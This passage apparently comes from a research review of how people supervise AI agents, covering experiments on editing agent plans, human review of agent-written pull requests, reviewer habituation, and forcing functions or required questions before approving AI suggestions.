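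*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could change its actions as it worked, a third could do both, and the last had to accept whatever the agent did. Everyone worked through the same six simulated tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo.

People who could edit the plan were able to add, delete, rewrite or split steps. During execution, people with control saw each proposed action and chose one of three responses. "Proceed" ran the action, "Feedback" sent the model a comment and produced a new proposal, and "Specify Action" let the person choose an action and fill in its details. They could also send feedback after an action ran and have the agent try again.

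The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole task in enough detail. The first figure under "After editing" is for people who could only edit the plan, and the second is for people who could also intervene during execution. The last four columns show how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Original plan | After editing | No control | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
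|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
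| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Overall, people with full control did about as well as people with none. The averages hide some real effects in both directions.

### Why editing helped one plan and harmed others

In the currency task, the agent had to buy euros and then sell dollars. The original plan put both transactions under one main step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Splitting the step would have fixed this, and the tutorial had explained the rule, but only about one in ten people who could edit the plan got the right result.

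The plan looked complete when read as ordinary English. People had to remember how the software would interpret it to find the fault. A current agent would probably carry out both transactions anyway, so this result shows more about how hard it is to predict an agent's interpretation of a plan than about how well people spot bad ideas.

On average, editing worsened each of the three plans that were already sound. Some decline was likely because these plans started with the top score, so edits could not raise it. But on the alarm task, editing also lowered the agent's success rate when it ran without further human control, from 95% with the original plan to 75% with edited ones.

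The experiment may have encouraged needless changes by teaching people to edit plans and giving them the tools to do it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Someone supervising an agent during a busy day might edit fewer plans, which would do less harm but also fix fewer faults.

People who could also intervene during execution did less damage to the alarm plan, with an average score of 4.8 instead of 4.3. Perhaps they had learned from other tasks how the agent turned each line into an action. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user edits. That would let people check the agent's interpretation before anything runs.

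The value of an edit button also depends on how often plans need editing. Half of the plans in this experiment were flawed. If nearly all of an agent's plans were sound, reviewers would have few faults to fix and many more chances to introduce one. A stronger agent might detect that an edited plan no longer matched the request and ask about it, but it might also follow the bad edit because a person had made it.

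### What people did during execution

Being able to intervene during execution clearly helped with one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. People who could intervene raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Assuming they spoiled no runs that would have succeeded, they rescued about 18% of those that would have failed. Most people still let the wrong trip go ahead, even though they had the request and could change the action.

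Of the 124 people with control during execution, 114 used it to change at least one action. They specified an action themselves 445 times and gave feedback 254 times. Specifying an action takes more work, but the agent then runs exactly what the person entered, while feedback only makes the model try again. With a model as weak as GPT-3.5-turbo, people may have decided it was easier to do the step themselves.

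People gave 163 of the 254 pieces of feedback after the action had already run. In a simulation, they could try again without consequences. If the agent had transferred money or sent an email, the same feedback would have come too late to prevent it.

### Why control didn't improve people's trust

He and colleagues expected that editing a plan would make people more critical of it, much as debugging does for programmers. They measured *calibrated trust*, which means trusting what is right and distrusting what is wrong. Overall, people's trust matched the plan's quality about 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit it.

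The results were especially discouraging for people who couldn't edit the plans. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of them trusted the flawed plans and 81% to 97% trusted the sound ones. If a statement of distrust counts as a rejection, their *d′* was about zero, meaning they could barely tell flawed plans from sound ones. They scored about 50%, the same as someone who trusted every plan without reading it.

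That measure is partly unfair to the participants. The researchers asked them whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but scored their answers against the researchers' own ratings of the plan. The researchers rated the credit card plan as flawed, yet it gave the right result in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so trusting it was sensible. They rated the trip plan as sound, but it gave the right result in 6% of those runs.

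The researchers also asked people whether they trusted the execution, and scored their answers against what had really happened. People were right 64% to 66% of the time in all four groups, so control during execution didn't help them judge the results either. Editing plans lowered people's confidence in the plans, and controlling the execution lowered their confidence in the execution. People with both kinds of control also found the work more demanding.

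### Who and what the experiment left out

He et al. recruited 347 people and kept 248, removing most of the others for failing attention checks. This is normal in online research, but an organization can't exclude its inattentive reviewers in the same way, so real users may catch fewer errors than these participants did.

They also removed four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Those four must have been able to edit, because only one of the agent's own six plans was low quality. Leaving them out makes editing look slightly safer than it was. The tests of control during execution also excluded cases where someone's edits had made the plan worse, although the table above includes those cases.

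The agent used an old model, so its success rates are limited evidence about current agents. Even with a top-rated plan, it got 235 of 717 tasks wrong. In nearly half of those, it failed to produce a valid action at some step, which should be much less common now. But approving a good plan still doesn't guarantee good actions, and users who see only the plan can't catch an error that the agent makes later.

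The interface also did not let people change the plan once execution had begun. A person who noticed during the currency task that the second transaction was missing could not add a step for it.

### Systems in which people and agents plan together

Newer systems let people change the plan while the agent works. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list directly or type a request for changes. The agent then shows the user an updated plan, and this repeats until the user accepts it. This lets the user see how the agent has understood an edit before it takes effect.

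Twelve people tried the system for an hour while running three tasks at once. They often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Adding preferences is a good reason to offer editing, but it isn't evidence that editing helps people catch errors. Three people were disappointed that the agent hadn't adopted their changes. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

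Magentic-UI's prompts for risky actions let users only approve or disapprove, and four of the 12 participants wanted a third option. Some participants noticed problems but didn't correct them. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another accepted a list of five recipes instead of six because it was "probably good enough", as the eye doctor did with advice that was "not completely wrong".

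The prototype's accuracy figures come from simulated users. On 162 research questions, the agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. The rate rose to 51.9% when a language model played a user who had a human-written guide to each question. The simulated user also supplied the final answer when the agent gave none, which happened in 18% of tasks. These results indicate how much a well-informed helper could add, but they don't test whether a real person would notice a mistake.

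*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar system into a document editor for scientists. Users can edit each step of the plan, assign it to the agent or themselves, and correct the agent's output before the next step begins. In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa for one task and an ordinary chat interface for another. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than chat (median 4 versus 3 out of 5). Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ reliably.

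The participants edited 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15. In Cocoa, they spent 33.6% of the session looking over the agent's output, compared with 54.1% in the chat interface, and they spent more of the session correcting output or doing steps themselves. Feng and colleagues see this as a move from passive reading to active involvement, but it could also mean that editing took time away from checking. The study didn't measure how many errors people caught, so either interpretation is possible.

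Some of the researchers did use the pauses to check the agent's work. Two removed unsuitable papers from its list before letting it continue, so that later steps wouldn't build on them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 participants used a spreadsheet agent that showed each action and let them intervene, and they detected errors that a review at the end would have missed. But the agent made its work both more visible and easier to control, and either change could have helped participants detect the errors.

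### The missing comparison of response options

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major agent platforms as moving beyond approve-or-reject prompts by adding other options, such as letting people modify an agent's actions. No published experiment seems to have tested this change directly by giving reviewers the same agent actions and varying only the response options.

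He and colleagues come close to testing whether giving feedback or specifying an action works better than a plain approve-or-reject prompt, but none of their participants had such a prompt. Participants who could give feedback and specify actions did better on the trip task than those with no control, though some of that improvement might have come from seeing the action and being able to stop it. Because the same people had both options, the experiment can't separate their effects.

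Other studies hold the response options fixed or change several things at once. Yan gave everyone the same 18 actions but varied which ones needed permission, and nobody could edit them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) varied when users confirmed the agent's work. Its 48 participants finished 13.54% faster when they confirmed intermediate steps, and 81% preferred this, but finishing faster doesn't mean they detected errors better. Cocoa differs from the chat interface in how it displays the plan, when it pauses and what the user can edit.

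*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) is more relevant to this question because its users could change a plan either by typing feedback or by editing its parts directly. They reported how easy each method was, how much effort it took, and whether the resulting plan matched their intent. Their answers can help a designer choose between the two methods, but they don't show whether people using either one would stop more bad actions than people who could only approve or reject.

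Giving one of Yan's groups an edit button would be a good start, but a test with a working agent is harder to run. Once a reviewer edits an action, the agent may propose something different next, and the groups are no longer reviewing the same actions. An experimenter could solve this by restoring the same state before every decision, as Canale and Soulis did, and then letting the agent continue several times from each response. Letting it continue from the unedited action too would show how often it recovers without help. A simpler version could stop after each reviewer's first decision, but it would miss any damage an edit does later in the run.

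## Comments and suggested changes in code review

In *code review*, colleagues read a developer's change to a program before it joins the shared code, and software teams have long given them more options than approving or rejecting it. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, a change submitted this way is called a *pull request*. Coding agents now open pull requests too, so a tool built for reviewing colleagues' work has become an approval interface for agents.

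### How reviewers and authors split the work

A reviewer on GitHub can attach a comment to a line of code or write a *suggested change*, which is replacement text that the author can apply with a click. The reviewer then approves the pull request, requests changes, or submits the comments without a decision. Reviewers normally don't have to give a written reason for approving.

Reviewers usually comment on the code and leave the editing to the author. Even a suggested change takes effect only if the author accepts it, so the author, who knows the code, can catch a bad suggestion. By contrast, when a reviewer edits an agent's tool call, the edited version runs immediately.

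This division also makes it easier to object. A reviewer can write "this fails when the list is empty" without working out the fix. By contrast, Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. In code review, the code's author has to make the fix, and both author and reviewer wait for another round.

When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person involved. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 agent-written pull requests that people had merged into the shared code. In 28, feedback led to another round of work, and in another 28, the reviewer changed the code directly. In 288, there was no visible sign of either.

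### Meta's trials of AI-written fixes

Meta tested what happens when reviewers see a fix as soon as they point out a problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a patch, a proposed edit that the code's author can accept. Meta ran two randomized trials in late 2024, each comparing patches from OpenAI's GPT-4o with no AI patches. In the first, reviewers saw the patch below their comment. In the second, the tool collapsed the patch for reviewers, who could still open it. Code authors saw the patch the same way in both trials.

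| Change compared with no AI patches | Reviewers saw the patch | Patch collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review, including waiting | +5.5% (*p* = 0.029) | +0.42% (*p* = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the code | +6.7% (*p* < 0.001) | +1.24% (*p* = 0.66) |
| Total time until the review closed | +3.0% (*p* = 0.095) | +0.26% (*p* = 0.67) |

The paper's text gives 5.5% for looking time as well, but with the same *p*-value as time in review, so the 6.7% in the results table is probably correct.

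Engineers told Meta that seeing the patches made them feel compelled to read and check them before approving a change, although nobody had asked them to. Reviews also took longer when more patches were shown, even if the reviewer only viewed them.

In the second trial, Meta collapsed the patches and no longer detected a statistically significant slowdown. This doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the trial's *p*-value for looking time is compatible with anything from about a 4% fall to a 7% rise. Meta also didn't randomly assign reviewers between the two versions, which ran in different weeks. Still, the engineers' explanation makes it likely that the collapsed display helped.

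Meta treated the extra time as a harm. It ran the trials to make sure that the patches didn't slow reviewers down, and it didn't measure how many defects reviewers caught, so the trials can't show whether review got better or worse. Reviewers might have spent the additional 6.7% stopping bad patches, or repeating checks that the author would have done anyway.

Authors accepted a patch for about 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second. These rates are also inconclusive, because reviewers could endorse a patch or mark it as bad, and the overall rate could have stayed the same even if they steered authors toward good patches and away from bad ones.

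Maddila and colleagues conclude that reviewers perhaps shouldn't take responsibility for fixing authors' code, since experienced reviewers are already busy. That is reasonable when an author will check the patch, but it is a poor guide for an agent's user, who may be the only person able to check anything.

### What an earlier comment does for the next reviewer

Code review tools usually show each reviewer the comments that others have already left. These comments might help reviewers by pointing out a kind of problem, or might distract them from everything else. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested both possibilities on 85 developers. Each developer reviewed one of two code changes, each with three bugs, two of them of the same kind. About half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of those two bugs.

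In one code change, the matching bugs could crash the program if a function received an empty value. Many reviewers don't look for this because they expect other code to prevent it. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't. The comment on the other code change was about a kind of bug reviewers normally look for, and it made no detectable difference.

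The researchers had expected the comment about empty values to distract people from the unrelated third bug. Fourteen of 21 people found that bug with the comment, and 14 of 17 found it without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups were also too small to rule out a substantial distraction. The evidence that a comment can remind people of a neglected problem is much stronger than the evidence that it doesn't distract them from other bugs.

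People didn't find the third bug more often, so the comment didn't simply make them more willing to object to everything. It may still have made them more willing to object to unchecked inputs, including harmless ones. Counting the planted bugs they found can't distinguish this from better judgment.

Code review comments point to a specific fault in the code, which may be why they helped and the label "Verify" in Skitka's experiment did not. An agent's approval prompt could similarly show why the user refused a related action earlier, though this experiment didn't test that.

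### The order of files

Most code review tools list changed files alphabetically, regardless of where the bugs are. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files lower in the list received fewer comments. The pattern held after they adjusted for the number of changed lines and for whether a file contained tests, since test files tend to come last and attract less discussion.

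An experiment with 106 participants, mostly software developers, tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers catch. Everyone reviewed five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants saw those two files in swapped positions.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule that left out one group of customers | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
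| Missing instruction that added the wrong shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet when asked afterward, about three-quarters thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. Reviewers who don't notice their attention fading are unlikely to correct for it.

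Fregnan and colleagues suggest putting risky files first. This helps only if the tool or the author can tell which files are risky, because some file always has to come last and reordering mostly shifts attention from some files to others. The same problem could arise when an agent asks for approval of several actions in one list, as happens in LangChain's default mode.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli summarize other experiments on reading order that had less encouraging results. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested 50 people and found no substantial evidence that the order of the changed parts affected how well they reviewed. People with more working memory were better at finding bugs that involved separate parts of the code.

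Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, studied reviewers who read the tests before the code being tested. They found as many defects in the main code as other reviewers and more in the tests, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code. Here too, reviewers seem to have shifted their attention from one kind of problem to another.

### Checklists and guided review

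Checklists are meant to direct reviewers' attention by listing what to look for. They can help with complex reviews but may make people do worse on simple ones, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research. A reviewer may need reminders of what to check in a tangled change, but may do better on a three-line change by thinking about those lines than by working through a list.

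In a guided checklist, the tool leads the reviewer through the items step by step and skips those that don't apply. This avoids irrelevant questions, but guided checklists haven't consistently beaten ordinary ones. Whoever writes the list also has to anticipate which kinds of fault matter, which is easier for a team's own code than for the actions of an agent that may do something nobody expected.

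*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes evidence that people review larger and more complex changes less well. Splitting an agent's work into smaller pull requests might therefore improve review more than adding instructions to a large one, though it would also give reviewers more decisions to make.

### How people review code written by agents

GitHub's records show how people respond to agent-written code in real projects, but they leave out much of what reviewers do. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and 22.7% had reviews only from other AI agents. People visibly took part in the other 15.9%.

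Within the same projects, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' code in the earlier figures therefore reflects which projects use agents and how those projects work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects through February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that people merged had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written ones. The table combines the main comparisons from both studies.

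| Measure | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review, same projects (Duma and colleagues) | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| A person visibly took part, same projects (Duma and colleagues) | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Merged without human review, February 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | about 12% | about 14% |
| No review comments (Agarwal and colleagues) | 50.2% | 37.9% |
| Only the person behind the pull request took part (Agarwal and colleagues) | 40.1% | 21.5% |

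How to interpret the last row depends on whether the agent counts as the author or a tool. The developer who gave it the task is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but is checking their own work if it is a tool. Agarwal and colleagues point out that independent review looks more common for agents' code than for human code if the agent is the author, and much rarer if it is a tool.

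A developer reviewing an agent's code didn't write it, so they may spot a slip that its author would have missed. But if they asked the agent for the wrong thing, they may approve code that does exactly what they asked. A colleague would be more likely to question the request.

Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) rated a required first review by the code's author or an AI tool, before a colleague gets involved, as the most helpful remedy for the growing burden of review. That could save colleagues' time, but the survey measured what developers found helpful, not how many bugs anyone caught.

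### A missing comment is not a missing review

A reviewer can read every line, find nothing wrong and approve without commenting. They can also discuss the code in a meeting or test it on their own computer, and GitHub will have no record of either. Duma and colleagues count pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they can't distinguish a review without comments from no review, and they warn readers not to take the figure as proof that nobody looked at the code.

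Pull requests often received no comments from human reviewers before agents wrote much code. Of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected, 26,685 (12%) had a review comment from a person. That share is far lower than in Agarwal and colleagues' data, which shows how much such figures depend on which projects are studied and what counts as a comment.

Differences between coding agents are another reason for caution. In the manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests, 29 of the 49 by GitHub's Copilot showed a round of feedback or a direct edit by the reviewer, compared with 1 of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Perhaps developers more often check and correct Codex's work before the pull request is opened, since reviewers are unlikely to care that much less about Codex's mistakes.

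Comments can also appear on code that nobody has examined. Duma and colleagues' category for human review includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". In projects with both human and agent authors, instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, made up another quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests, but less than 2% of their comments on human-written ones.

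A developer who tells an agent to fix something may have read the code carefully or may only have seen that an automatic check failed. Either way, the developer requests changes and the agent makes them, as a human author would have done before. This doesn't always reduce the work of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Agents' code can therefore receive fewer comments overall and still take more effort once somebody starts to discuss it.

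Merge rates have a similar weakness as a measure of review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests, of which people merged 68.4% of those that only humans had reviewed and 45.2% of those that only AI tools had reviewed. The difference may arise because human review improves the code, but also because people spend their time reviewing changes they already want.

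### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Most reviews left comments without a decision, so a review that didn't approve usually wasn't a rejection.

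The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines, down from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than slower reading. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward everyone.

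Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust does, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as on how closely someone looks. If the code got better, an equally careful reviewer would approve more and comment less.

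Better agents may explain the change, since all four main agents in the data received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same trend from what appears to be the same set of reviews, so it adds little independent support.

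This decline in visible scrutiny can coexist with the rise in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found, because more projects may require someone to review an agent's code while frequent reviewers become quicker to approve it. To tell whether these reviewers also miss more bugs, researchers would need to plant known ones, as Fregnan and colleagues did, or trace later failures to the pull requests that introduced them.

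## Written reasons and required questions before approval

GitHub lets reviewers explain an approval but normally doesn't require them to. An agent's approval interface could hold an action until the reviewer writes a reason. Having to write one may make reviewers think more carefully about the decision, or they may just learn to enter a stock answer.

Designers can ask reviewers for written input in several ways. An *optional note* is a comment that the reviewer can leave blank. A *required reason* is an explanation that the reviewer must give with a decision, and it can be required for approvals, rejections or both. A *required question* is one that the reviewer must answer before either approving or rejecting.

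Suppose again that the agent is about to send Marta Lind the draft contract. If the approval screen has an optional note field, most people would leave it blank. If it requires a reason, a hurried user could type "Marta needs the contract", which is true but can be written without checking the file. The question "Which version of the contract is this?" is harder to answer without reading the file name.

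Effort asymmetry predicts different results depending on which decision takes more work.

| What the interface asks for | Work to approve | Work to reject | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional note | A click | A click | Little change |
| Reason for rejecting | A click | Writing | Fewer rejections |
| Reason for approving | Writing | A click | More rejections |
| Reason for either decision | Writing | Writing | Slower review, no clear tilt |
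| Question before the decision | An answer and a click | An answer and a click | Slower review, no clear tilt |

Requiring reviewers to justify approvals should shift their response criterion, so that they stop more bad actions but also more sound ones. It would raise their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell the two apart, only if writing the reason led them to look at something they would have missed. Beck and colleagues instead required people to type the correct figure when they flagged a suggestion as wrong, and those people flagged fewer suggestions, both right and wrong.

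The table also omits the work that follows a rejection. A user who rejects an agent's action usually still wants the task done, so they have to suggest an alternative or do it themselves. If that takes longer than typing a reason, approving is still easier.

### Forcing functions for AI advice

A *forcing function* is a step the reviewer must complete before the interface accepts a decision. Medicine used versions of this before AI advice was common, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI suggestions.

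The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

Buçinca and colleagues showed some people the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, which showed the suggestion only on request, after the person had made a first choice, or after a 30-second delay. People weren't asked to give a reason for their choice in any of the designs. The term "forcing" is loose, because the on-request design didn't force anyone to do anything.

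| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, measured against people without any AI, who got 49% of those meals right. The designs also didn't improve overall results. A quarter of the scored meals had a wrong suggestion, so the averages imply that people agreed with correct suggestions about 72% of the time when they saw them immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing.

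If any departure from the AI's suggestion counts as a rejection, the catch rate rose from 36% to 52% and the false rejection rate from about 28% to 33%. As a result, *d′* rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and the criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that people became somewhat better at judging suggestions and more willing to depart from them.

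When nearly all of an agent's proposals are sound, requiring reviewers to write reasons or answer questions before approval would add more wrongly rejected proposals than correctly caught errors. The requirement therefore suits only actions that could do serious harm.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to keep.

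Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only those who enjoy such thinking reliably improved at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Later studies have mostly tested variations of the idea rather than repeating the experiment. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that de Jong and colleagues withheld part of the AI's explanation so that people had to work out the rest, and that Kazemitabaar and colleagues made learners reason through a programming problem before seeing the AI's code. They also say that Buçinca and colleagues made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs in Buçinca and colleagues' study did that.

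### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested required questions. Their 214 participants reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Each task came with a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the draft repeated it.

Participants first rated how ready the work was. They then answered the questions for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a flawed plan as caught if the feedback identified the problem.

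One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either by selecting an answer from a list or writing their own. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". The questions had no right or wrong answers.

The table lists the differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Cramér's *V* and *r* both measure the strength of an effect, where 0 means no effect.

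| Measure | Reliable difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting flawed work | Assumptions lower than what-if | *V* = 0.19 |
| Accurate feedback | Assumptions higher than what-if | *V* = 0.12 |
| Changing the first rating | Assumptions higher than no question | *V* = 0.12 |
| Changing the first rating | Assumptions higher than what-if | *V* = 0.12 |
| Mental demand of the questions | Assumptions lower than both together | *r* = 0.12 |
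| Rated helpfulness | Both together higher than assumptions | *r* = 0.17 |
| Rated helpfulness | Both together higher than what-if | *r* = 0.10 |

The assumptions group accepted less of the flawed work than the what-if group, with a *V* of 0.19. That is a gap of about 15 to 19 percentage points if people accepted between a fifth and four-fifths of the flawed work on average. A gap of that size would be a useful improvement, but the what-if group accepted more flawed work than any other group. The assumptions group also accepted less than the control group, but that difference was not reliable.

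The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions rather than hypotheticals more strongly than it supports asking questions at all. The statistical tests also treat multiple judgments from the same person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

An appendix meant to correct for this seems to contradict the main result. After adjusting for differences among people and tasks, it reports the lowest accuracy for the assumptions group, 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. The most likely explanation is that the analysis predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, since its results exactly reverse both the original ranking of the four groups and which tasks people found harder.

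If so, the group asked about assumptions did 19 points better than the control group, which was asked no question. But the appendix gives two *p*-values for that comparison, 0.002 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.33 after. Correcting for four groups should have raised the value only to about 0.01, so the advantage over the control group is uncertain.

Dropout may also have affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to the four groups in turn, yet 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the less patient people left, those who remained may have been more careful reviewers to begin with. Tedium probably doesn't fully explain the difference in numbers, because 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both kinds of question.

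Even the control group did more than an ordinary approval prompt requires, because all participants rated the work twice, wrote feedback, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. The questions might help more when added to a plain yes-or-no prompt, or people without a bonus might answer them carelessly.

### Why the assumptions question may have worked

In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud as they used the designs. Before any question appeared, five of them had focused more on the draft than on the plan. Both questions prompted people to return to the source documents and to steps they hadn't examined. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. After the assumptions question, that person noticed that the plan relied on information the source didn't contain.

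The assumptions question also gave people information, because an AI model had written a possible assumption and a false alternative for each step. The what-if questions, by contrast, came from a fixed template. Reading the assumption may have helped people more than having to pick it over the alternative. An experiment could test this by showing another group the same assumptions without requiring an answer.

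Ghosh and colleagues say users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but their results don't clearly support this. The ratings for the two questions didn't differ reliably, and in the interviews six people preferred the assumptions question, four preferred what-if and one preferred no question. The combination of the two questions is a better example of people liking a design that didn't help them more, because they rated it highest.

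Overall workload didn't differ reliably among the groups. But each person reviewed only five pieces of work in about an hour. By the fiftieth review, a question could become tiresome, and reviewers might have learned which answer gets them through fastest.

### A reason that colleagues can read

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that don't need them. Meeker and colleagues tested whether requiring doctors to justify these prescriptions would reduce them. The review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the justification prompt worked in an earlier pilot.

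When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for such an infection, the record system showed a summary of the treatment guidelines and a prompt to justify the order in the doctor's own words. The prompt included a warning that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor left the box empty, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the record. Doctors could cancel the order without writing anything. The prompt didn't appear for patients whose chronic conditions exempted them from the guidelines.

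*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reported the pilot, which was small and found no significant effect. Meeker and colleagues' larger trial had better results. It also tested *peer comparison*, in which clinicians learned how their prescribing compared with their peers'. The University of Southern California gives the rates of unnecessary prescribing at the end of the trial and a year after the researchers removed the prompts and comparisons.

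| Group | End of the trial | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control | about 14% | about 12% |

By the follow-up, the gap between the justification group and the control group had shrunk from about 8 percentage points to 2. The effect of peer comparison lasted better. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' explanation that careful prescribing had become part of the professional self-image of clinicians in the peer-comparison group, while the justification group had depended on the prompts. This explanation fits the results, but the follow-up didn't test it.

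The fading matters less for an approval interface, because the prompt would stay in place. But it suggests that writing reasons changed what doctors did at the time more than it changed their habits.

Doctors could cancel without writing anything, so the extra work fell on the choice the researchers wanted to discourage. Doctors also couldn't skip the box unnoticed, because colleagues would see that they had given no reason. The guideline summary may have helped too. The trial tested these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

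Peer comparison, which required no written reasons, worked at least as well, so concern about looking bad to colleagues may have mattered more than the writing. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children, also found more consistent effects from accountability and feedback than from digital tools alone.

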